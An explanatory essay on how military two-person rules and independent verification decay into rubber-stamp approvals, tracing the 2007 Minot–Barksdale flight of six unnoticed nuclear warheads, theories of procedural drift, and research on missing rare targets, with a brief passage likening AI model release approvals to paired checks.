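# How military two-person checks turn into rubber stamps, and what keeps a second reviewer independent

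## What a paired check is and when it becomes a rubber stamp

A paired check is any rule that requires a second person or team to verify or approve what a first has done. Pharmacies and banks use such rules, and armed forces rely on them for work in which one mistake or one disloyal person could do the most damage, such as storing and moving nuclear warheads and launching the missiles that carry them. These rules depend on the second person examining the work. But signing takes seconds and an examination can take an hour, so a unit can keep collecting signatures long after its people have stopped examining anything.

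Two episodes in the US Air Force's nuclear forces made this problem public. On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, while the crews who loaded and flew it believed its missiles held harmless payloads. In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that officers who control nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests.

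### Three arrangements that people confuse

The two-person rule requires two qualified people to be present together, each able to spot a wrong act by the other. To launch a land-based nuclear missile, for example, two officers must each turn a key. The keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, according to *Two-man rule*, an online reference article from The President and the Bomb.

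The Air Force applies the rule well beyond the launch centre. Under its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), commanders mark out "no-lone zones", where nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or one of its critical components. "Surety" is the military's word for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Each member of a pair must be certified as personally reliable, know the safety requirements of the task, have finished the training and be assigned to the job. Each must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". They repeat the training every 15 months, including a closed-book test of at least 20 questions with a pass mark of 80 percent. Two people with only interim certificates cannot form a pair, and a guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the partner of someone inside. If one member does something wrong, the other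 must step in at once and report it.

Separation of duties splits a task so that the person who does the work cannot also approve it. The two people need never meet. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a payroll office, where the person who authorizes a paycheck should not be able to prepare it. In the military, a weapon programme manager who wants to run a special test on a nuclear system must evaluate how the test could weaken safety, then send that evaluation with a request to the weapons division of the Air Force Safety Center, which decides. Similarly, the people who store and count the tamper seals for nuclear components cannot be the people who install them.

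The same glossary entry lists the two-person rule as a type of separation of duties, which is one reason the terms get mixed up. The classification makes sense for a computer system, because the software only has to confirm that a second, different authorized user has pressed the button. For people handling weapons, it hides an important difference. A launch crew performs one act side by side, while a programme manager and a safety official do different jobs, perhaps in different states and weeks apart.

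An independent check is one whose result does not depend on what the first checker found, said or assumed. Engineers usually call this independent verification. The clearest account of it comes from the civilian side of the nuclear industry, in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), written for the contractors who run the department's facilities. There, verifiers are independent if they have not been influenced by watching the work or taking part in it. The department advises separating the two people by time and distance. Suppose an operator reads a step aloud, checks a label, turns a valve and ticks the item off. A colleague who watched will naturally assume the operator did it correctly, but the operator may have misread the step or the label, or gone to the wrong valve. A verifier who arrives later, walks through the procedure alone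 and reads the label will probably find the mistake.

Cruise missiles are a military example, because a missile with a warhead looks much the same from outside as one with a dummy payload. *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, Major General Douglas Raaberg's 2007 inquiry into the Minot flight, describes the checks then in force. The first two people to enter a storage shelter had to shine a flashlight into a small window on each missile and read the payload label inside. The driver who towed the missiles away also had to verify the payload before hooking up the trailer. Before take-off, the bomber's radar navigator, who belonged to a different crew, had to check every missile again.

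### Error, malice and coercion

The two-person rule works best against a lone wrongdoer. Some official definitions mention only this purpose. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, for example, is meant to ensure that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. The rule also makes coercion harder, because someone who blackmails or threatens one launch officer gains little without a hold over the other officer at the same moment and in the same locked room. The U.S. Air Force has grown more modest about what the rule can achieve. *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) said the rule should make sure a lone individual "cannot" carry out a wrong act on a weapon, whereas the current instruction speaks of minimizing and detecting opportunities for such acts.

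Separation of duties has a similar aim. According to NIST's security catalogue, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, it reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". A dishonest official must recruit an accomplice, who may refuse or talk. Its value against error is much less certain, because it depends on the information the approver receives. In the special-test example, the Safety Center bases its decision on the programme manager's own evaluation, plus an independent review "if required". If the manager overlooked a hazard and nobody ordered the review, the approver receives a tidy document that doesn't mention the hazard.

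Independent verification is meant to catch honest mistakes. The Department of Energy assumes that any operator, however proficient, will sometimes make a mistake, and that two operators are unlikely to make the same one independently. How much a second checker reduces errors depends almost entirely on that independence.

These differences explain why a check against malice can be useless against error. Two loyal technicians can enter a shelter together, follow the two-person rule, and still bring out the wrong missiles because they share a work order that names the wrong ones. The rule keeps either of them from stealing or sabotaging anything alone, but catching the mistake requires a second source of information, which a partner standing in the same place with the same work order may not have.

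Preventing tampering and verifying work independently can conflict. The two-person rule requires partners to watch each other, but the Department of Energy warns that watching will spoil a verifier's judgment. Sending the verifier an hour later would avoid this, but it would leave the first person alone with the weapon. In a no-lone zone, anyone who discovers that a lone person had the chance to tamper must report a violation.

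For jobs that the two people cannot do separately, such as setting a throttle valve or fitting an electrical jumper where a mistake could shut down critical equipment, the department has a compromise called "concurrent dual verification". The operator and the verifier each identify the component on their own and agree on the action before one acts and the other observes. This keeps some independence at the step where misreading a label would cause harm. The Air Force's procedure in 2007 handled the conflict by using a pair inside the shelter for security and requiring other people at later stages to read the payload for themselves.

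### Approval without examination

A rubber stamp is an approval given without the examination it certifies. The signature is genuine, the signer has the authority to give it, and the thing approved is usually sound. Raaberg recorded an unusually clear example in the scheduling office of Minot's munitions squadron, the unit that looked after the weapons. Every Thursday the operations officer and a representative of each section signed a cover sheet to approve the coming week's schedule. They had seen summary slides, but none of the senior people responsible had reviewed the complete schedule, which listed the specific tasks.

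An approval can also be a rubber stamp in part. A checker who examines one missile and signs for twelve has rubber-stamped eleven.

A rubber stamp differs from both collusion and honest error. A colluder knows that something is wrong and signs anyway, by agreement with the person whose work is under review. In an honest error, the checker examines the item with reasonable care and misses the fault, as every checker sometimes will. Someone who rubber-stamps a check may be loyal, competent and quite sure that all is well, but usually because a colleague seemed sure. Raaberg described this habit among Minot's schedulers, who "trusted each other, but never verified the information they received".

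All three leave behind the same completed form. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened if the item had been faulty. A careful checker would have caught the fault some of the time. A colluder would have seen it and kept quiet. A rubber-stamper would have signed anyway, because the item's condition played no part in the decision. Some cases are borderline, such as an inspector who glances at a label for half a second, so it is probably best to treat the distinction as one of degree.

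The distinction matters because the remedies differ. To prevent collusion, *NIST SP 800-53*, as reprinted by G5 Cybersecurity, recommends rotating the people who give joint approvals, so that no pair works together long enough to arrange it. Rotation does little about rubber-stamping if everyone in the pool has the same habit. More training helps a checker who looked and did not recognise what was there, but does little for one who knows how to read the label and did not go to the window. Software alone does not help either, because it can confirm that two different accounts clicked "approve" but not that either person read the file.

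### What a working check needs

A paired check works only if the second person looks directly at what is being checked, knows what a fault looks like, has enough time, and can say no without penalty.

Checking the object itself means reading the label in the missile's window instead of relying on the schedule, the slide or a colleague's assurance, any of which can be wrong. The Department of Energy accepts substitutes, such as reliable remote instruments, where direct inspection would expose the verifier to significant radiation. It does not excuse anyone from checking a valve just because an indicator light shows the valve's position.

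The most common requirement in the rules is that reviewers know what a fault looks like. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (2024) require both people in any operation on a nuclear weapon to be able to detect incorrect procedures in the task at hand. An older order, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, requires technical knowledge and also "being in a position to detect" a wrong operation, since even an expert can miss an error if their view is blocked. The fault must also be visible, so the bomber rules require units to maintain a positive means of telling nuclear munitions from the training shapes and ferry payloads that resemble them.

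Time is easier to leave out of a rule, because a checklist can list every step without allowing enough time to do them. The Air Force does reserve time for the reviewer when it certifies the design of nuclear equipment. If no separate safety study is necessary, the programme must submit its own evaluation at least 60 days before it needs the certificate. If the Safety Center orders an independent evaluation, that is due at least 20 days before the same date. A programme that files on the last permitted day therefore leaves the reviewer at most 40 days, and if it files late and the certificate date doesn't change, the reviewer has even less time.

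The freedom to say no without penalty is the hardest of the four to write into a regulation. The Air Force gives both members of a pair a duty to stop a wrong act, but a junior airman still doesn't know what will happen if he objects. Even the prospect of a late aircraft and an irritated sergeant can be enough to keep him quiet. The Department of Energy suggests training people in a questioning attitude and in ways to resist undue influence. Separating reviewers from the organisation whose work they check probably helps more, because they have less to lose by saying no. When the Air Force's Nuclear Weapons Center does an independent safety analysis, the office doing the work must not be directly responsible for designing, producing, maintaining or operating the item, and the center must notify the Safety Center if it cannot ensure that independence.

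### Model releases

Armed forces now face the same problem with artificial intelligence. An AI model consists of its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that are set by training and determine how the model behaves. A model release is the decision to allow a particular trained version into use, for example to pick out vehicles in aerial photographs. Nobody can tell from the weights whether the model will mistake a school bus for a missile launcher, so its developers have to test it, and they have their own reasons to want the tests to go well. A release therefore needs someone else's approval, as the movement of a warhead does. The Air Force already handles some non-AI software this way. Programs that directly control the critical functions of a nuclear weapon need a safety certificate, and the Safety Center can order an independent evaluation deep enough to confirm that the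 developers' own is correct and complete. Modified systems must meet the same requirements as new ones. Further training changes a model's weights, so approval of the earlier version is no evidence that anyone has examined the new one.

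## Minot, August 2007: how six warheads passed every check on the base

At Minot, too, someone changed the plan after the approvers had signed off on it. In mid-August 2007 the base's munitions squadron agreed to ship two sets of cruise missiles to Barksdale. A supervisor then replaced one set with another, but nobody updated the slides that most of the squadron worked from. On 29 August a team collected the original set, whose six missiles still had their warheads.

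By August 2007, the Air Force was routinely flying Advanced Cruise Missiles from Minot to Louisiana as it retired them. Technicians at Minot first replaced the warheads with harmless payloads, making the missiles nuclear-inert. A B-52 carried twelve on each trip, six under each wing on a mount called a pylon. Raaberg found that planners had chosen these "tactical ferry" flights over ground shipment because they would finish the move in 8 months instead of 24 and save $1.6 million.

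Two inquiries reconstructed what went wrong. Raaberg interviewed more than 70 witnesses in September 2007, but several of the airmen closest to the missiles used their right to stay silent. An advisory panel led by General Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff, examined the rules and talked to crews who handle such weapons. It reported its findings in the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

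### A change that missed the slides

The munitions squadron planned a week at a time, using PowerPoint slides that a junior airman prepared for the planning meetings and a longer list of specific tasks called the job breakout. On Wednesday 15 August the section heads met to plan the following week, when technicians would prepare two pylons for the next ferry flight. The slides listed pylons GZ203 and GZ377.

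The slides also listed the wrong task for both pylons. They showed "Upload Package", a standard bundle of work that left out some of the steps for a ferry flight, instead of "Tac Ferry Prep". At Thursday's approval meeting, the section representatives relied on the slides and signed the cover sheet, as they did every week. Nobody caught the error, though anyone could have by comparing the task with what a ferry flight needs.

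Some time after that meeting, the leaders of the weapons maintenance section told the schedulers to replace GZ203 with a third pylon, GZ358. The change was sensible because some limited-life parts in GZ358's missiles were closer to expiring, but Raaberg found no record or approval of it. The schedulers updated the job breakout but not the slides.

So the technicians prepared GZ358 and GZ377. By Tuesday 21 August the squadron had logged both pylons as being in the maintenance building, while GZ203 was still in its storage shelter with six live warheads. The next day the section heads planned the week of the flight, and the slides again showed GZ203 and GZ377, this time as the pylons to tow to the bomber. The operations officer signed the cover page. Raaberg reports that no one noticed the squadron had prepared GZ358 but was about to ship GZ203.

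The last meeting before the flight, on Thursday 23 August, was hurried because the building was due to lose power and the supervisors wanted to finish first. Someone from the weapons-handling section wrote down the two numbers from the slides, copied them onto a whiteboard in the section's office with 29 August as the date of the move, and briefed his colleagues. The outdated number now appeared in several places, and every copy came from the same slides.

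Raaberg's report is inconsistent about the official printed schedule. Early on, he writes that the version the wing commander approved listed GZ203, so the tow crews were carrying out "a scheduled event". Later he writes that the printed schedule listed GZ358 and that supervisors ignored it and used the slides. He may be describing printouts for two different weeks. In the Defense Science Board's account, which is closer to the later passage, the change appeared in the movement plan but not in the documents people used every day.

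If the printed schedule listed GZ358, anyone who checked it on the morning of the move would have seen that the team was after the wrong pylon. If it listed GZ203, checking it would have made a careful person more confident in the mistake, and only a source outside the scheduling process could have exposed the error.

Each pylon had a build-up sheet that recorded its missiles and warheads by serial number. The order governing the ferry flights required the squadron to send the sheet with the pylon, but the maintenance section left it out for GZ203. Raaberg concluded that anyone who reviewed the sheet properly would have recognized from the serial numbers that the missiles held nuclear warheads.

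### Twenty-two minutes in structure 1854

On the morning of 29 August a handling team went to the weapons storage area to collect the two pylons. It opened the shelter that held GZ377 at 8:20 and closed it at 8:42. The driver who towed that pylon admitted that he hadn't done the payload check his instructions required, because he was "under the impression that this package for sure was Tac Ferry". The package was Tac Ferry, so skipping the check did no harm.

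At 8:49 the team opened structure 1854, which held GZ203 and four other packages of missiles. Before anyone began other work, the first two people inside had to read every payload label and confirm that each missile was undamaged, wasn't leaking fuel and showed a safe indication. The Defense Science Board put this check at about 45 minutes.

According to the base's security log, the shelter had been open for 22 minutes when GZ203 left. If each of the five packages held the usual six missiles, the team had 44 seconds per missile, even if it spent no time hitching the trailer. Raaberg thought a complete check was impossible in that time. The team had also begun hitching the trailer while the inspection was supposedly under way, a shortcut that had become common at B-52 bases.

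Lack of time doesn't explain the whole failure. All six missiles on GZ203 had warheads, so a look through any one of their windows would have been enough to stop the move. A team in a hurry could have skipped the four packages that were staying and still caught the mistake by checking the one that was leaving. Raaberg could find no reason why the team had not checked at least that one.

Witnesses gave contradictory testimony about who was supposed to check GZ203. One airman said that he had sent two others to check it while he and a colleague inspected the remaining packages. He said they finished the check and confirmed that the pylon was "good to go", although nobody had been seen using a flashlight or a checklist. One of the two men denied receiving the order. He said that he was new to the job, that his part was to open the doors, and that he had never inspected a weapon. Raaberg believed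 him. The driver who towed GZ377 saw nobody carrying a flashlight. Raaberg cites no witness who saw anyone read a label on GZ203.

The driver who towed GZ203 also skipped his own payload check. Some witnesses said drivers could rely on the team's check if they confirmed that someone had done it. Raaberg found no credible evidence that either driver had received a proper confirmation.

A simpler clue was visible on the outside of the pylons. Minot marked ferry loads with two letter-size sheets of paper reading "TAC FERRY PACKAGE", one on each side. Security cameras photographed both pylons as they left the storage area, and the sheets are visible on GZ377 but missing from GZ203. Raaberg called it "simply baffling" that nobody noticed the difference. It is perhaps less baffling given that the squadron labelled the harmless missiles and left the live ones bare, so the missing sheets were the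 only warning of the six nuclear warheads.

### The chief who said the pylon was not ready

One person objected that morning. During a phone call with the assistant head of the weapons-handling section, the chief of the maintenance bay that prepared missiles for ferry flights learned that the team was collecting pylon GZ203. She told him it had never been through her shop and wasn't ready to go. He said he would get back to her.

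The assistant head looked into the maintenance chief's objection. The first ferry schedule he opened on the squadron's shared drive did not include GZ203, which supported what she had told him. He then called the tow-team chief, who was still at the shelter and told him that he was reading the wrong schedule, that GZ203 was due to go, and that the head of their section had written it on the office whiteboard. The assistant head found another schedule that listed GZ203, looked at the whiteboard, and was satisfied. According to the maintenance chief, he never called her back.

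Raaberg held that he had a duty to settle the matter with her before the team continued. She was very knowledgeable, and Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the operation immediately if he had told her what he had found.

The assistant head probably felt that he had checked thoroughly, since a colleague, a schedule and a whiteboard all agreed. But they agreed because they repeated the same mistake. The whiteboard was a copy of notes from the meeting on 23 August, the tow team had its instructions from the same section, and the schedule he accepted contained the same outdated entry. The maintenance chief's information was independent, because she knew which pylons her own people had worked on.

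However, neither inquiry describes a rule that required her approval before a pylon left storage. Once she had raised the problem, the outcome depended on whether one colleague would pursue it, and he had to weigh her word against a move already in progress.

### A database that nobody opened

The tow team needed permission from Munitions Control, the squadron's control room, before taking a pylon to the flight line. Air Force rules made this office responsible for knowing the status and location of every nuclear weapon assigned to the base. The controller could verify a pylon by looking it up in a tracking program called MUNSCON or by reading its build-up sheet.

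The controller did neither and gave permission for both pylons. He had also arranged for the shelter to be opened without making sure that the team had a work order. The timeline in *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007) puts the failure to check the database at about 9:25, when the warheads were already on their way to the aircraft.

This check would have been the easiest, since it required no flashlight or trip to the shelter. The scheduling error did not affect it, because MUNSCON recorded what was inside the missiles, regardless of what the squadron intended to ship. The entry for GZ203 was correct. When Raaberg wrote his report some weeks later, the program still listed a warhead in each of the six missiles.

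It is less clear why the controller didn't look. He testified that controllers did not usually verify a pylon's status when it moved and that nobody had trained him to do so. His supervisor confirmed that he had never taught his controllers either way of checking a weapon's status, then invoked his right to silence. But elsewhere in the report, Raaberg writes that the staff had been "taught and directed" to use the program. The testimony is probably better evidence, because it is more specific and went against the supervisor's own interest. If it is right, the control room's permission had become a rubber stamp partly because the people giving it did not know what they were supposed to check.

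### One missile out of twelve

The drivers left the two pylons in front of the bomber. A loading crew then attached them to the wings and inspected all twelve missiles for a white "S" on a green background. Raaberg found that the crew did this correctly. But the symbol shows only that a missile isn't armed, so a live missile in a safe condition displays it too. The manuals did not require the crew to look at the payload, so the crew could have followed every instruction without discovering anything wrong.

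The B-52 stayed on the flight line overnight without the extra guards that an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons normally gets, because nobody knew it needed them. Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for operations, admitted this at the hearing printed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). In his opening statement he had assured the senators that the weapons were secure throughout.

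The crew from Barksdale arrived on the morning of 30 August. The radar navigator had to check all twelve missiles but looked at the payload of only one, on pylon GZ377 under the right wing. That payload was harmless, as expected. The six warheads were under the left wing. No one checked that the aircraft's forms included the required record of the inspection.

Each pylon carried a single type of payload, so checking one missile on each side would have found the warheads. Checking one missile picked at random from the twelve would have had a one-in-two chance of finding them. The navigator told Raaberg that the training had covered only spot checks, but most of the witnesses agreed that even a spot check should include both pylons.

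An officer at Minot had designed a course to teach ferry crews how to check each missile and tell the different harmless payloads apart, and he shared it with Barksdale. Selected crews at Barksdale instead read through a binder on their own, and the guidance put little emphasis on the navigator's inspection. The bomber also flew with a minimum crew, so there was no second navigator to share the work.

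The B-52 took off at 8:40 and landed at Barksdale at 11:23. Its crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, but in an emergency they could have dropped them to save weight, believing they were dummies. Darnell told the senators in a written answer that the chance of an aircraft accident releasing plutonium from such a warhead was "very small, albeit not zero".

### The crew that looked

The bomber then stood on the ramp at Barksdale for about nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008). The base's munitions crew unloaded it between 7:00 and 8:30 that evening. Before taking the missiles to storage, they checked the payloads, as their procedure required, and found that one pylon held nuclear warheads. They reported it at once and put the weapons under proper guard. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing, said that nobody had missed the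 warheads for more than 36 hours. By the logged times, a little over 35 hours passed between GZ203's departure from its shelter and the end of the unloading.

The Barksdale crew had no more reason for suspicion than anyone at Minot. They expected harmless missiles from a routine flight, and every unit before them had treated the load that way. They found the warheads by doing the required check that the Minot handlers had skipped. This is good evidence that the check worked, and that people who expect to find nothing can still find something if they look. Neither inquiry measured how often Barksdale's crews skipped the check, so the discovery doesn't show that they always did it.

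Raaberg thought Barksdale's maintenance staff would have caught the scheduling error before a pylon moved, and Minot's aircrews would have found the warheads before take-off. He couldn't test either claim. If he was right, the flight combined the weaker part of each base's operation, Minot's scheduling and Barksdale's aircrew.

### How many checks were there?

The two inquiries agree that nobody at Minot identified the warheads, but they describe different checks. The Defense Science Board counts one payload verification by the crew that opened the shelter and three more by other groups. Raaberg's account includes the control room, which the Board leaves out, but omits a check beside the aircraft that the Board includes.

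| Stage | Raaberg | Defense Science Board |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the shelter | First two people inside read every payload label | Opening crew verifies every payload |
| Hitching the trailer | Tow driver verifies the payload | Convoy crew verifies the payload |
| Permission to move | Control room checks the database or build-up sheet | No check listed |
| Arrival at the bomber | No check described | Crew chief verifies the payloads before accepting them |
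| Attaching the pylons | Loading crew checks safe indicators only | Loading crew checks each missile's status |
| Before take-off | Radar navigator verifies every payload | Aircrew verifies every payload |

The Board and Raaberg disagree less about the loading crew than it first seems. Neither gives the people who attach the pylons a duty to identify payloads, and Raaberg recommended changing the manuals to add one. Their main disagreement is about the crew chief. The Board writes that he must verify the payloads when the convoy arrives, and that he failed to. Raaberg never mentions such a person, and neither do the lists of failures that the Air Force gave to reporters and senators.

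Raaberg is probably more reliable than the Board on what the rules required that day, because he cites the technical orders for the loading crew by number and traced what each group did. The Board cautioned that its description came from directives, checklists and conversations with leaders of the bomber wings, and might not match what individual teams routinely did.

The crew chief's check may have existed and Raaberg may have overlooked it. A more worrying possibility is that senior people at the bomber wings believed in a payload check at the aircraft that no one there had instructions to carry out. In that case, the navigator, who arrived the next morning, would have been the only person beside the aircraft with a duty to look inside a missile.

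### Who paid for it

Raaberg told the Senate committee that about 25 people had failed to do something their jobs required. Roughly ten were involved in the failures on 29 and 30 August, and the rest in the scheduling errors. The Air Force relieved the commander of Minot's munitions squadron soon after the flight. In October 2007 it also relieved three colonels: Minot's wing commander, the head of its maintenance group and the head of Barksdale's operations group.

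By the February 2008 hearing, the Air Force had removed seven leaders from their posts and taken action under military law against 13 people. It had also temporarily withdrawn permission to do nuclear work from 90 people, some of whom turned out not to have been involved in the incident. Minot's bomb wing lost its certification for nuclear missions and regained it in March 2008, after months of preparation and a successful inspection. The two colonels relieved at Minot had been in command only since June 2007.

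## How routine shortens a check

After interviewing crews at both Minot and Barksdale, the Defense Science Board panel was less sure that other crews did their checks than the Air Force had implied by punishing the people who skipped theirs. Handlers, loaders and aircrew were confused about what the procedure for moving a cruise missile required. Over the years, the B-52 bases had also adopted shortcuts that nobody above the wing, the unit that runs a base's bombers, had properly reviewed.

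Procedural drift is the gradual departure of daily practice from the written procedure, without anyone deciding to change it. Checks are especially prone to it because skipping one saves time immediately and rarely does visible harm. Reading every label in a shelter takes a crew about 45 minutes and nearly always confirms what they expected. A crew that skips the labels finishes sooner and usually delivers the same harmless missiles, so their supervisor can't tell from the result whether they did the check. New airmen learn the short version from their colleagues, and after a few years many don't know they are leaving anything out.

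### Shortcuts at the bomber bases

Teams at the B-52 bases hitched up the trailer during the shelter check to save time. Witnesses described this to Raaberg as a "concurrent" or "continuous" operation, in which the tow driver could leave the payload check to the team.

Overlapping the two jobs removes the point at which work has to stop, even though the same tasks still get done. Under the written procedure, a pylon stays where it is until someone has read its labels. If a tractor is already attached, the pylon is ready to leave whether or not anyone has read them, and a careful inspector holds up the convoy.

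Minot kept harmless missiles in the same shelters as live ones, so the rules required a readily visible sign on every harmless load. Crews had once put placards on several sides of the pylon and orange cones around it. By 2007, according to the Board, they used only one sheet of paper, placed somewhere on the pylon. Raaberg counted two sheets, but found that their number and position varied and that the wing had no consistent procedure for who should remove them before a flight.

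It isn't clear that anyone broke a rule. The Air Force's instruction told units to identify such loads in a way that was easy to see, for example with a placard or rope, but the Board found no directive that described the marking itself. A sheet of printer paper arguably met the requirement, and an inspector had no standard for rejecting it. Raaberg wanted the Air Force to adopt a single placard that "shouts" and that nobody could easily remove without a work order.

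Crews had also come to read the word "verify" loosely. Their checklists told both the team opening a shelter and the aircrew to "verify which payload is installed", but some of the people the Board interviewed did not think this required a physical check. On that reading, a crew could verify a payload by looking at the schedule or asking a colleague. Some were also unsure whether the nuclear procedures applied to missiles without warheads. The Board pointed out that the same checklist applied to every nuclear-capable cruise missile, whatever its payload. Any other arrangement would defeat the purpose, because crews would decide how carefully to check a missile by assuming they already knew what it carried.

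Barksdale aircrews shortened the check by inspecting only a sample of the weapons. Leaders of the base's operations group testified that some members of the navigator's squadron believed this had become a habit there. Raaberg traced the habit to a gap in training. The initial B-52 course had cut its nuclear classroom teaching to three hours on a computer and replaced its one nuclear flight with a simulator session. Its instructors believed that crews learned nuclear work after they graduated, while the squadrons assumed that the course had already taught navigators to inspect every weapon in a load. Some pilots and navigators thought the checklist required a full inspection, others thought a partial one was enough, and many said "It depends." According to Raaberg, the crew that flew the warheads to Louisiana had never touched a real cruise missile.

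### The signatures the bomber force gave up

The Air Force once required people to physically check a bomber weapon's serial number, record it and sign a formal document each time the weapon changed hands. The weapon passed from the team that opened the shelter to the convoy, then to the crew chief beside the aircraft, and finally to the aircrew. The Air Force dropped this requirement for bomber weapons but kept it for the warheads of land-based missiles.

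This was more like a decision than a gradual change. The reason the Board heard was that land-based warheads routinely leave the base for missile sites in the surrounding country, while bomber weapons moved only within the base, for exercises. The reasoning was sensible until March 2007, when the Air Force ordered Minot and Barksdale to start flying cruise missiles between them. From then on bomber missiles left the base regularly, but without the signatures. Raaberg found a custody transfer form for aircraft weapons, dated 1978, still on the Air Force's forms website, but knew of nobody who used it.

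The Board asked the Air Force to restore the signed transfer form, with serial numbers, at every change of custody outside the storage area. A rule that covered only live weapons might not have stopped the flight, because everyone at Minot thought they were moving dummies and might never have taken out the form. The Board's version avoids this problem by covering every nuclear-capable cruise missile, loaded or not.

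A serial number also means little until someone compares it with a record of which missiles hold warheads. Crews can rubber-stamp a custody form as easily as Minot's section heads rubber-stamped the weekly schedule, for example by copying the number from the line above. Still, a form that requires the number stamped on the missile gives the signer a reason to go and look at it, which the weekly cover sheet never did. Such a form would probably have improved the odds of catching the mistake.

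### Challenger and the Black Hawks

Two studies of other disasters offer rival accounts of how competent people let a safeguard decay. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. Vaughan showed that engineers had known of damage to these rings since 1981, although the design allowed for none. Each time they found some, they investigated, worked out why the joint had held anyway, and formally accepted the risk. The next safe landing seemed to prove them right, and they came to expect damage that had once alarmed them.

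Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She first suspected that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule, but concluded that they had largely followed the rules, including the procedure for granting waivers.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organizations, examined how two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters in a no-fly zone over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing 26 people. A US radar plane was monitoring the area at the time. The orders for the zone required fighters to sweep it before any other aircraft entered. The helicopter crews had long been flying in before the sweep, and they stayed on a radio frequency that the fighters did not use. These habits suited their work, but the fighter pilots expected to meet no friendly aircraft that morning and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters.

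In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook called the underlying process practical drift. Planners write rules for the rare moments when every unit depends on every other. On ordinary days the units work almost separately and the rules seem excessive, so each group replaces them with practices that suit its own job better. This does little harm until the units suddenly depend on each other again, and each one acts as if the others still followed the original rules.

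The two accounts differ on what the people involved could see. Vaughan's engineers saw the warning signs, argued about them and signed documents accepting them, so the official standard changed. In Snook's case the written rules stayed the same while practice changed in several places at once, and nobody considered the combined result at any meeting. An outsider could have followed the change from flight to flight in NASA's files, but would have concluded from the orders for northern Iraq that all was well.

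Minot fits Snook's account better. The checklists still required a check of every payload, but the handlers, tow drivers and navigators each followed a shorter version, and neither inquiry describes a review that considered those shortcuts together. On most days the shortcuts caused no problems, because the schedule was right and the missiles were harmless. When the schedule was wrong, each group needed at least one of the others to have done the full check.

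The abandoned custody signatures look more like Vaughan's case, because the Air Force changed a requirement officially and for a stated reason. But her theory also requires repeated warning signs that people notice and explain away, and the Board mentions none before the bomber force gave up the signatures. Snook's theory doesn't fully fit Minot either, because his units were unaware of one another's habits, while Minot's handlers and tow drivers worked side by side and the drivers' shortcut had a name.

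### Why people miss what is rare

Both theories concern organizations. Psychologists have found a further cause in how individuals search, and it would operate even in a unit with perfect rules. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers whether cluttered images contained a tool. The images imitated X-rayed luggage and were made of overlapping, half-transparent photographs of objects. Volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe's group proposed that a long run of correct "nothing there" answers leads people to end each search sooner, often before they reach the target.

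In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that the volunteers had often seen the tool and pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools in 1,400 images each. Ten could not change an answer, and their results matched the earlier experiment. They missed 10 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 19 percent when a tenth did, and 31 percent when one in fifty did. The other ten, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed 4, 10 and 10 percent in the same three conditions.

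This seriously limits the original finding, since it suggests that about two thirds of the misses at the lowest frequency were slips of the hand. It doesn't rule out the effect, because misses still rose from 4 to 10 percent in the group that could correct itself. That rise was not statistically significant, but the test was small, with ten people and 20 rare targets each. Later work by Wolfe's group also suggests that haste isn't the whole problem, since the miss rate stayed fairly high when the researchers penalized people for answering too quickly.

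The broadest review, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It examined whether people miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them from their surroundings or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to distinguish targets, but it reduced their willingness to report one by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Novices and professionals did not differ reliably.

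That figure is probably too high for most real work. The shift was larger when the experimenter told people after every image whether they had been right, which seldom happens on the job. The smaller studies tended to report more extreme results, which can mean that journals favored striking findings. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because those lacked sufficient data.

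*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have found the effect outside the laboratory in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare. The effect may be worse for the rarest targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs studied players searching for illegal items in a screening game. The players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

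*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several remedies that Wolfe's group tried for missed rare targets. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not raise detection, and neither did having two people search together, which is discouraging for anyone who relies on paired checks. The only remedy that raised detection was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, which is similar to planting faults in real work, but it also produced more false alarms.

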